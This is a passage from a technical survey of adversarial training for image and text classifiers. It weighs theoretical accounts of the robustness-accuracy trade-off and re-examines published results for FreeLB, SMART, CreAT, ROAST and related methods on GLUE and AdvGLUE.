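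A finite sample from that distribution would nevertheless pass their test. In the example with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair of inputs from opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 almost certainly differs by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is over 60 times the attack radius of 0.06, yet no classifier for this distribution can be 99% accurate and more than 19% robust. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference in any single feature, and in high dimensions two unrelated inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one. The attack works by shifting the class averages, which are only 0.06 apart in each weak feature. Separation between sampled images therefore can't rule out an unavoidable trade-off.

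The training results in the same paper are more informative about current methods. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 99.8% on the training set to 83.5% on the test set, compared with a drop from 100% to 93.8% for ordinary training. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, but it generalized poorly to new ones.

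Yang and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.4%, more than 7 points below ordinary training.

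### How limited data can produce a cost

Training on perturbed examples with correct labels can make a model less accurate even if a perfect model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* using linear regression, where a model multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. They assume that when several sets of weights fit the training data, training picks the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

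Suppose the true weights are $(2,0,1)$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(0,0,1)$. Now add a second example, $(1,1,0)$, with its correct target of 2. The first two weights must now sum to 2, so the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(1,1,1)$. The first weight has moved closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is now wrong by 1.

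Whether this helps depends on how large the features usually are. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squared sizes of the first two features in the population, with the features uncorrelated. The average squared error on clean inputs changes from

$$4\lambda_1\quad\text{to}\quad\lambda_1+\lambda_2.$$

If both features have an average squared size of 1, the extra example reduces the error from 4 to 2. If the second feature's average squared size is 10 instead, the error rises from 4 to 11. The extra example isn't a small perturbation of the first, but Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general formula that covers any set of extra examples. The clean error can't rise if all features have equal weight in the population, or if the examples are varied enough to determine all of the model's weights.

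They also give an example closer to adversarial training, in which the true function is a staircase. A smooth curve through a few points on the staircase is nearly straight and predicts well. Each step is flat, so forcing the curve to be flat close to each training point is correct locally, but the bends this requires make its predictions less accurate farther away.

If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as data increases. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training did narrow with more labelled images. They then tested robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels extra images and a second network trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled ones. They proved that this method eliminates the loss in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The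 table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\epsilon=8/255$, with 500,000 unlabelled images in the last two rows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The fair baseline for robust self-training is ordinary self-training, because both used the extra images. Against that baseline, the loss in clean accuracy is 4.6 points, about 40% smaller than the 7.9 points lost without extra data.

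The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### How these results fit together

The proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether a robust and accurate classifier exists and whether the model can represent it. Nakkiran proposed another possibility in 2019, that such a classifier exists but is too complex for the model to represent.

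| Explanation | Does a robust and accurate classifier exist? | What happens with unlimited data? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible weak features (Tsipras and colleagues) | No | The cost remains |
| Model too simple (Nakkiran) | Yes, but the model can't represent it | The cost remains unless the model grows |
| Limited data (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Yes, and the model can represent it | The cost disappears |

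Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the third row is the most realistic for images. They reason that people can't see the perturbations, and so already classify images robustly and accurately, and that neural networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a model that matched human robustness might also lose its accuracy advantage over people. Also, fitting random labels shows only that networks can memorise, not that they can represent a robust classifier for new images.

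The two groups also report opposite effects of adding data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but fell behind ordinary training as the dataset grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more data. Both patterns could occur at different dataset sizes. Min and colleagues (2020) proved for a simple model that with weak attacks the gap first widens and then closes as data increases, but that it never closes when attacks are strong enough to change the correct answer.

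Limited data is probably a substantial cause of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, since extra images and dropout both reduced it. The evidence doesn't show whether some loss would remain with unlimited data. Under all of these accounts, the loss can be very small when $\epsilon$ is small relative to the differences between classes that the model relies on.

### Errors under noise and the nearest adversarial example

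A separate argument connects adversarial robustness to corruption robustness. Ford and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image $x_0$. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can cause an error, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. If $d$ is the distance from $x_0$ to the plane, the error rate under noise is $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

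$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a linear model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma=0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$ and the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the typical length of the noise is $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, about 24 times that distance. The model therefore has an adversarial example very close to the image even though it classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly. To move the nearest error out to 0.5, the error rate under the same noise would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million.

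Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks roughly followed this relationship. In one case, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. They also cite the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. If a classifier makes 10% errors at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.13 of an error.

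This is a reason to expect that adversarial training, which moves errors farther away, will also help with noise. The argument is compatible with a loss of clean accuracy, because clean and noisy images are different distributions and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. It doesn't extend to corruptions that don't resemble noise. On the most severe contrast corruption of CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Their MNIST network is an exception even for noise. It withstood small perturbations better but didn't improve under Gaussian noise, because its errors don't follow the linear pattern.

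Kireev and colleagues explain why training on noise can be insufficient, despite the close link between noise and adversarial robustness. In high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise has about the same length, so training on it minimises average loss on the surface of a sphere but does not guarantee low loss inside it. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on images with noise of $\sigma=0.05$ had its lowest loss close to that noise level and a higher loss on images with less noise. Adversarial training targets the worst-case loss throughout the ball. However, a large radius can still lower corruption accuracy, they add, because it lowers clean accuracy and that drop carries over to corrupted images.

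### On-manifold and off-manifold perturbations

None of these arguments explains why text encoders such as BERT lose less clean accuracy than vision models. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation based on the data manifold, the region of input space where real data is common. Most possible pixel arrays, for instance, look like static and lie far from any photograph. They argue that adversarial examples on the manifold improve clean accuracy by acting as useful extra training data, while those off it mainly improve robustness.

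Whether an attack produces adversarial examples on or off the data manifold should depend on how much of the available space the data fills. Altinisik and colleagues estimate a layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its data varies, from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. They then divide it by the layer's width. When this ratio is low, a perturbation can leave the manifold in many directions. BERT and RoBERTa had a high ratio in their first layers, where text methods normally perturb embeddings, and a lower one in later layers. Three vision models and three decoder language models, which generate text, showed the opposite pattern. The authors also measured how much of an adversarial example can't be reproduced from the data's main directions of variation, which gave mostly consistent results.

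They then tested SMAAT, which perturbs the layer with the lowest ratio. In BERT and RoBERTa, this is the last layer. The table compares SMAAT with FreeLB++, a FreeLB variant that perturbs the first layer, on news topics (AGNEWS), film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (YELP). Each cell gives BERT's clean accuracy, then its average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks, in percent.

| Perturbed layer | AGNEWS | IMDB | YELP |
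|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 34.2 | 92.2 / 8.7 | 97.0 / 8.0 |
| First (FreeLB++) | 95.1 / 47.1 | 93.2 / 32.6 | 95.6 / 10.6 |
| Last (SMAAT) | 94.6 / 73.5 | 92.2 / 67.4 | 97.0 / 75.9 |

The robustness results fit the account well, but the clean-accuracy results fit it less well. First-layer perturbations raised clean accuracy on two datasets but lowered it by 1.4 points on YELP. More importantly, if off-manifold perturbations are the reason vision models become less accurate, last-layer perturbations should have the same effect on BERT, but they did not lower its clean accuracy. With RoBERTa, SMAAT changed clean accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.1 points. When Altinisik and colleagues perturbed successively higher layers of BERT on YELP, robustness rose and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

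SMAAT may explain part of this because it freezes every layer below the perturbed one. Only the final classifier therefore changed in these experiments, which limited how much clean accuracy could fall. The comparison between first and last layers is thus also a comparison between training most of a network and training a small part of it.

The evidence for the difference between text and images is a correlation across a few models that also differ in pretraining, tasks and how researchers chose the perturbation radius. The second measure treats the manifold as a flat subspace, which is a crude approximation. The account also doesn't easily explain differences within one model, such as the gain on sentiment and loss on commonsense reasoning that Wu and colleagues found for BERT.

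The construction by Tsipras and colleagues conflicts with the manifold account more directly. Their attack makes an input look like a clean input of the other class, so the perturbed input stays on the manifold, yet training against the attack lowers clean accuracy. On-manifold perturbations can be expected to help only if they preserve the features that distinguish the classes.

Decoder language models would provide a better test. Like vision models, they have a low ratio in the first layer, so perturbing their embeddings should lower clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues measured the ratio in decoders but compared accuracy only in encoders, which they used as classifiers, safety filters and document retrievers.

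## Experiments on text classifiers

Most AdvGLUE tests of adversarial fine-tuning apply FreeLB, SMART or InfoBERT to BERT or RoBERTa. These methods usually leave clean accuracy on GLUE unchanged or slightly higher, but they can lower it on harder reading and reasoning tasks. Their effect on AdvGLUE is inconsistent, and random perturbations often give similar gains.

### How FreeLB, SMART and InfoBERT change fine-tuning

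Ordinary fine-tuning runs a batch of texts through the model once and then updates the parameters. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, runs several perturbed copies of the batch before each update:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the word embeddings.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards. The backward pass gives one gradient for the parameters and another for the perturbation.
3. Save the parameter gradient. Then move the perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if it has left the allowed radius.
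4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ saved gradients, then update the parameters with their average.

If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{K-1}$ are the successive perturbations, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,X+\delta_t,\,y).$$

Standard PGD training uses its earlier passes only to find a perturbation, then updates the parameters with the last one. FreeLB updates the parameters with gradients from every pass, including the early ones in which the text is almost clean.

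SMART keeps the ordinary loss and adds two penalties:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda_s\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x)\big)+\mu\,D\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\bar\theta}(x)\big).$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, while $\lambda_s$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty works like the one in TRADES, but perturbs embeddings. The second compares the current predictions with those of $\bar\theta$, a running average of the parameters from earlier steps, and so discourages the model from changing too fast. Because the second penalty involves no perturbation, comparing SMART with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial penalty.

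InfoBERT adds two terms that control the model's internal representations. One limits how much information they keep about the exact input. The other encourages the representation of the whole sentence to share information with word representations that matter to the task and that an attack can't easily disturb. InfoBERT works with or without adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues don't report which version they tested, so its results are weaker evidence about adversarial fine-tuning.

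### Scores in the 2021 benchmark paper

The table gives the scores that Wang and colleagues published for the large versions of both models. The last column is an average of six accuracies, not the official five-task average, and was recalculated from their task scores.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE, official average | AdvGLUE, six accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 50.65 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 53.22 |
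| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 47.92 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 47.15 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 34.49 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 30.78 |

SMART raised both RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score and its clean accuracy. The paper's text gives the AdvGLUE gain as 3.71 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.50. On BERT, a closely related model, SMART instead lowered the AdvGLUE score by 3.4 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

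FreeLB gained 0.3 points on the official average but lost 2.7 on the average of six accuracies. Its clean gain of 0.8 points is also slightly inflated, because the paper lists only accuracy on QQP for FreeLB, while RoBERTa's average includes the lower F1 score. Using accuracy for both reduces the gain to about 0.6 points.

The next table shows the changes by task. Each cell gives the change in AdvGLUE score and then in GLUE score, in points relative to ordinary RoBERTa.

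| Task | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −7.6 / +0.6 | +3.2 / +0.5 | −10.9 / +0.2 |
| MNLI | −4.4 / +0.9 | −15.6 / +0.9 | +0.6 / −0.3 |
| RTE | **+25.0** / +4.4 | **+16.8** / +0.1 | −5.9 / **−12.6** |
| QNLI | −0.3 / +0.9 | +9.8 / +0.9 | +2.4 / +0.5 |
| QQP | +4.8 / −0.9 | −12.8 / +0.6 | −7.0 / +0.3 |

SMART's entire net gain on AdvGLUE comes from RTE, where it scores 70.39, compared with 45.39 for ordinary RoBERTa. On the other four tasks, SMART averages 49.5, about 1.9 points below RoBERTa. RTE also accounts for roughly three-quarters of SMART's gain on clean data.

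A 25-point change is far too large to result from the choice of 304 test items, but it may be weak evidence about adversarial training. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, and models with equal clean accuracy can score very differently on its altered items. ELECTRA and DeBERTa both score 90.25% on clean RTE, but 23% and 79% on AdvGLUE's version. Always answering "no" would score 59.5% on the altered items, which is better than ordinary RoBERTa does, so part of SMART's gain could come from predicting "no" more often.

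Unequal tuning may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary RoBERTa for 10 epochs at one learning rate on every task. For SMART, they searched over a grid of settings and reported the best model, without saying which data they used to choose it. For FreeLB, they tried every combination of settings in the official code. Their appendix lists no RTE-specific setting that would explain the difference between SMART and RoBERTa, and no results from repeated runs.

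InfoBERT's drop in clean accuracy also comes entirely from RTE, where its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. On the other four tasks, it averaged 0.2 points higher than RoBERTa. A poor training run on a small dataset could produce this pattern, so the overall drop of 2.4 points is weak evidence that the method generally lowers clean accuracy.

### Which alterations the models withstand

FreeLB's gains were nearly the reverse of what its method would suggest. Training on small changes to embeddings should help most against misspellings and near-synonyms, because these change a sentence the least. The table gives accuracy by type of alteration, with the five word-level attacks averaged into one row.

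| Alteration | RoBERTa | SMART | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level attacks | 56.0 | 62.0 | 52.3 |
| Rewritten syntax | 50.5 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| Added distractions | 41.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Human templates on negation and time | 37.8 | 39.3 | 66.9 |
| Human templates on numbers | 28.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| ANLI | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.0 |
| AdvSQuAD | 35.1 | 31.6 | 64.9 |

FreeLB lost 3.7 points on word-level attacks and gained 29 points on two kinds of human-written examples. The gain may come from better handling of negation and time, or from a change in which labels the model tends to predict. For instance, all 57 AdvSQuAD items have the label "not answered", so a model that usually predicts this label will do well on them whether or not it uses the text.

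SMART's results look closer to what the theory predicts, with a gain of 6 points on word-level attacks, but about 5 of those points may come from one task, RTE. The score for each attack is an average over tasks, and RTE counts for a fifth of it. The estimate of 5 points assumes that SMART's gain on RTE was spread evenly over the attacks.

### Clean gains and losses on other tasks

AdvGLUE's five tasks all involve classifying a sentence or a pair of short texts. Wu and colleagues tested whether adversarial fine-tuning also helps BERT-base on other kinds of task. These included finding names in text (WNUT), answering questions about dialogues (DREAM) and exam passages (RACE), and commonsense reasoning (HellaSwag and AlphaNLI). The table shows their clean results, averaged over five runs, with F1 for QQP and WNUT and accuracy for the rest.

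| Training | MNLI | QQP | WNUT | DREAM | HellaSwag | AlphaNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 71.6 | 48.6 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Plain adversarial | 85.2 | 72.9 | 49.7 | 63.8 | 36.0 | 64.9 | 63.0 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 72.7 | 48.8 | 64.5 | 39.2 | 65.1 | 63.3 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 73.0 | 49.9 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 67.0 | 68.0 |

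Every method improved scores on MNLI and QQP, the two tasks that also appear in GLUE. But plain adversarial training, FreeLB and SMART each lost 2.0 to 2.5 points on RACE, and plain adversarial training also lost 3.4 points on HellaSwag. The common claim that adversarial training raises clean accuracy on text therefore holds mainly for the sentence-level tasks researchers test most often.

The paper reports that FreeLB averages 56.4 over the last five tasks, 0.1 points above ordinary training. But FreeLB's scores on those five tasks average 56.0, which is 0.3 points below ordinary training.

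The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the size of the perturbation. FreeLB scored 39.8% on HellaSwag with an attack step of 0.001 but 36.6% with a step of 0.1. Tuning the step for clean accuracy, as is usual in text, can therefore hide a loss that would appear with a stronger attack. The version with the best clean score may also have had little adversarial training.

Wu and colleagues attribute the inconsistent gains to differences in which part of the model an attack disturbs. A BERT classifier has a pretrained encoder, which turns text into vectors, and a small new classifier on top. On HellaSwag and DREAM, adversarial perturbations raised the loss but changed the encoder's output little more than random ones did. The researchers infer that on these tasks the training mostly made the top classifier more robust, with little effect on the encoder.

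Their own method, CreAT, therefore makes the attack disturb the encoder as well. If $h(x)$ is the encoder's output, it looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\Big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\tau\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A larger $\tau$ puts more weight on changing the encoder's output, and $\tau=0$ gives plain adversarial training.

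CreAT raised clean scores on all seven tasks, including the two on which plain adversarial training had lost the most, which supports the explanation. However, when Wu and colleagues removed the loss term and attacked only the encoder's output, accuracy rose on DREAM and AlphaNLI but fell to 83.5% on MNLI, below ordinary fine-tuning, so disturbing the encoder alone isn't enough to improve every task.

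### FreeLB and CreAT on AdvGLUE

FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score on AdvGLUE's development set from 35.4 to 37.6 over five runs. Gains of about 5 points each on QNLI and RTE made up more than three-quarters of this improvement, while the SST-2 score fell by 0.7. The overall gain of 2.2 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score on this set.

MNLI is the clearest case in which both clean and adversarial accuracy improved. With FreeLB, clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points, and accuracy on AdvGLUE's two MNLI sets rose by 0.9 and 2.6 points. The clean gain is fairly reliable because the ordinary test set is large, but the AdvGLUE gains are well within the noise of its small development sets.

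The best-known AdvGLUE result for CreAT comes from continued pretraining. Wu and colleagues continued training pretrained models to predict hidden words, with CreAT perturbations added, and then fine-tuned them in the ordinary way. DeBERTa's published test average rose from 59.1 to 61.1, but this gain doesn't measure the effect of adversarial fine-tuning.

CreAT's gain with DeBERTa shrinks to 1.6 points under the official averaging rule and to 1.2 points as an average of the six accuracies. CreAT improved SST-2, QQP and QNLI by 4 to 7 points, but lowered RTE by 7 and both MNLI scores by 1 or 2. The ordinary DeBERTa score came from the public leaderboard, so that baseline did not have the extra pretraining that the CreAT model received.

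The BERT experiment had a better control. BERT-base scored 36.4 on the development set after 100,000 more pretraining steps without perturbations and 39.1 with CreAT, so the perturbations added 2.7 points beyond the effect of longer training. Adversarial pretraining is promising, but it needs far more compute. Training took about 30 hours on 16 graphics processors for the base model and about 100 hours for the large model.

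### ROAST

*ROAST* (Kim, Mao and colleagues, 2023) combines adversarial fine-tuning with restrictions on which parameters can change. The adversarial fine-tuning is ordinary. It takes a single gradient step on the embeddings to create a perturbed copy of each text, then trains on the sum of the clean loss, the adversarial loss and a penalty for different predictions on the original and the copy.

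The other part is meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. During each epoch, ROAST sums each parameter's squared gradients to measure its importance to the task. In the next epoch, it uses these totals to randomly select which parameters to update, favouring the more important ones.

The researchers compared ROAST with ordinary fine-tuning and 12 other methods on RoBERTa-large, running each method with three random seeds. They trained on SST-2 for sentiment and on MNLI for entailment. The table shows clean accuracy on these two tasks and average accuracy on sets of adversarial text.

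| Training | What it changes | SST-2 clean | Sentiment, adversarial | MNLI clean | Entailment, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 96.3 | 66.3 | 90.0 | 48.6 |
| WordDrop | Removes random words | 96.4 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 52.5 |
| R-Drop | Switches off random parts of the network | 96.4 | 69.0 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| R3F | Adds tiny random noise | 96.6 | 69.1 | 90.4 | 50.3 |
| AdvEmbed | Adversarial embeddings | 96.5 | 69.9 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
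| FreeLB | Adversarial embeddings | 96.3 | 70.1 | 90.3 | 49.5 |
| SMART | Adversarial embeddings, slower change | 96.9 | 70.1 | 90.7 | 52.3 |
| ROAST | Adversarial embeddings, selective updates | 96.9 | 72.6 | 90.6 | 51.3 |

None of the four adversarial methods in the table lowered clean accuracy. The gains on SST-2 are tiny, since even ROAST's 0.6 points amount to about five of the 872 sentences. SMART's gain of 0.8 points on MNLI was measured on a much larger test set. Kim, Mao and colleagues also used validation accuracy to choose each method's settings, which favours methods with more settings to try.

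AdvGLUE supplies only one of the five test sets in the adversarial sentiment score and two of the nine in the adversarial entailment score. The rest are human-written challenges and sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Because the baseline is the same kind of model that some of the attacks targeted, almost any change in training could improve on it. Consistent with this, 12 of the 13 alternatives to ordinary fine-tuning raised the sentiment score and 11 raised the entailment score, and several of these alternatives had no adversarial component.

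ROAST combines adversarial perturbations with selective updating, and one experiment tested each part separately. On sentiment, adversarial perturbations alone raised the adversarial score from 66.3 to 69.9, selective updating alone raised it to 70.3, and full ROAST raised it to 72.6. The two parts seem to complement each other, but a gain of about 4 points did not require an adversarial search.

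RIFT, an adversarial method that also trains the model to retain its pretrained features, came closest to trading clean accuracy for robustness. It had the highest adversarial score on entailment, 53.3%, and was the only method to lower clean MNLI accuracy, from 90.0% to 89.7%. SMART raised clean MNLI accuracy but lowered the average on seven other entailment datasets from 64.3% to 63.3%, while FreeLB raised that average slightly, to 64.9%.

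Replacing whole words during training may reduce clean accuracy more than perturbing embeddings does. Kim, Mao and colleagues tested VAT-D, a word-replacement method, on SST-2. It raised the adversarial score to 70.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. That drop amounts to only about four more misclassified sentences, however, and adding ROAST's selective updates reversed almost all of it.

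### Random perturbations as a control

Random perturbations might produce the same gains as adversarial ones by discouraging the model from relying too heavily on exact inputs.

In the most direct test, Wu and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations under the same training objective. The table gives clean accuracy over three runs.

| Training | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
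| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random perturbations | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The search added 1.1 points on MNLI, 0.4 on DREAM and nothing on AlphaNLI, although the paper states that adversarial training was better on all three tasks. So the search seems to improve clean accuracy on MNLI more than random noise does. The experiment didn't include AdvGLUE, so it didn't measure robustness.

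The ROAST comparison covers robustness but is less well controlled. On adversarial sentiment text, the random methods (WordDrop, R-Drop and R3F) average 69.2%, and the adversarial methods (AdvEmbed, FreeLB and SMART) average 70.0%. The random methods lead on entailment, 51.3% to 50.7%, and WordDrop, which only removes random words, scores higher there than any of the adversarial methods. The two groups have nearly equal clean accuracy.

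These random methods change the text or the network in different ways, and none uses noise the same size as the adversarial perturbations. R3F's noise has a scale of 0.00001, while the adversarial methods could take steps as large as 0.1. R3F also penalises differences between two predictions for the same text, and that penalty may matter more than the noise.

Tong, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances*, tested R3F on AdvGLUE using BERT-large and three seeds. R3F raised the average development-set score from 40.2 to 41.4. As with SMART on RoBERTa, the score rose sharply on RTE (from 41.7 to 50.1) and fell on SST-2 (from 47.6 to 38.5). Both methods penalise unstable predictions, but R3F does so without an adversarial search, so the similar results suggest that SMART's large gain on RTE may not depend on adversarial perturbations.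 A stronger test would replace SMART's adversarial perturbations with random noise of equal size on the same RoBERTa model.

### MATCH-TUNING and IM-BERT

Two methods without an adversarial search report larger gains on AdvGLUE than most adversarial methods. Tong and colleagues propose MATCH-TUNING, which mixes the encoder's outputs for different texts in the same batch. If $h_i$ is the output for text $i$, the classifier receives

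$$z_i=\sum_j M_{ij}h_j,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h_j)}{\sum_k\exp(h_i\cdot h_k)}.$$

The method gives more weight to texts with similar outputs. Early in training, the encoder hardly separates the classes, so mixing in other texts acts like random noise. Later, outputs for texts with the same label become more similar, so the method mostly averages examples of the same class.

MATCH-TUNING raised BERT-large's AdvGLUE development average from 40.2 to 44.4, a gain of 4.1 points. More than half of the gain came from RTE, where accuracy rose by 10.8 points. The method also improved clean performance on all four GLUE tasks in the paper's main comparison, by 1.6 points on average over ten seeds.

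RTE is the only task for which Tong and colleagues report clean and AdvGLUE scores for both R3F and MATCH-TUNING:

| Training | RTE, clean | RTE, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 41.7 |
| R3F | 72.4 | 50.1 |
| MATCH-TUNING | 74.1 | 52.5 |

Both methods improved both scores, but RTE's AdvGLUE development set is so small that a 10-point gain means only about eight more correct answers. In a separate experiment on MNLI, MATCH-TUNING made little difference. Clean accuracy rose from 82.8% to 82.9%, and the two AdvGLUE scores rose by about half a point and one point. MATCH-TUNING added about 3% to the average training time, while R3F added 64%.

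IM-BERT, the method of Kim, Park and Kim, changes the network instead of the training examples. The researchers treat the layers of BERT as successive steps in solving a differential equation. In an ordinary step, a layer calculates a change from the previous layer's output. IM-BERT instead looks for an output $h_t$ that satisfies

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+\gamma\,\phi_t(h_t),$$

where $\phi_t$ is the layer and $\gamma$ is a step size. The unknown $h_t$ appears on both sides, so the model approximates it with several steps of gradient descent. This is the implicit Euler method, which keeps errors in the starting point from growing when the equation is linear and stable. That guarantee doesn't carry over to a full language model, whose layers are not linear, so the case for IM-BERT rests on its test results.

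IM-BERT's six accuracies on the AdvGLUE test set averaged 40.7, compared with 32.4 for an ordinary BERT-base that Kim, Park and Kim trained themselves. The gain was largest on SST-2 (22.9 points) and QNLI (15.4), while accuracy on QQP fell by 5.2. The paper gives no clean GLUE scores for the finished models, so the gain may have come with a loss of clean accuracy.

The evidence is weaker for IM-RoBERTa, because the paper has no ordinary RoBERTa baseline. With each model's score averaged over six accuracies, IM-RoBERTa gets 51.7 on the test set, 1.1 points above the score that Wang and colleagues published for RoBERTa and 1.5 points below the one for SMART. The paper also averages results over word-level, sentence-level and human-written examples, with equal weight for each group, and IM-RoBERTa beats SMART and FreeLB on this average. But compared with the published RoBERTa scores, it gains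 12 points on human-written examples and almost nothing on automatically altered text.

Kim, Park and Kim also compared FreeLB, SMART and R3F under matched conditions. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 or 500 examples from each task and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average on AdvGLUE's development set.

| Training | 1,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.0 | 36.5 |
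| R3F | 35.5 | 35.1 |
| SMART | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| FreeLB | 35.2 | 35.8 |

None of the three methods beat ordinary fine-tuning at either size. The differences are within sampling error, but they don't support the idea that these methods improve robustness most when data is scarce. IM-BERT scored up to 41.8 with 1,000 examples.

Applied to every layer, IM-BERT needs about six times as much computation as BERT. Using it only in layers 4 to 6 cut this to a little over twice as much and gave slightly better accuracy on AdvGLUE's SST-2 items, 41.2% against 39.2%, though 148 items are too few to show that the difference is real.

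One comparison in the same paper needs caution. It lists development-set averages of 30.2 for SMART and 31.5 for R3F, both below ordinary BERT, and credits them to Wu and colleagues, whose table of AdvGLUE development results includes neither method. The tests with limited data are more reliable because Kim, Park and Kim trained all the models under the same conditions.

### Generative language models

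These experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, so their results may not hold for chatbots and other models that generate text. Wang and colleagues left tests of large generative models to future work, and Kim, Park and Kim plan to extend their method to such models.

Adversarial fine-tuning of a chatbot also tends to have a different goal, which is to make it refuse harmful requests even when an attacker rewrites the prompt to avoid a refusal. Robustness then means the share of such attacks that fail. A model could reach 100% by refusing every request, so researchers have to check that it still answers harmless ones and that its answers are as good as before. AdvGLUE measures neither refusals nor the quality of longer answers. Researchers would need to run GLUE and AdvGLUE on the same chatbot before and after this training to find out whether it also helps the model classify altered text.

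## Experiments on image classifiers trained only on adversarial images

Image classifiers trained only on adversarial images usually lose clean accuracy, and they don't reliably gain accuracy on ImageNet-C. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 29.1% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Kireev and colleagues objected that the networks in such tests were trained with perturbations too large for common corruptions. With much smaller perturbations, their networks gained 8 to 9 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lost less than 2 points of clean accuracy. On larger photographs, the same methods gained less than 1 point.

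### Tests of published robust networks

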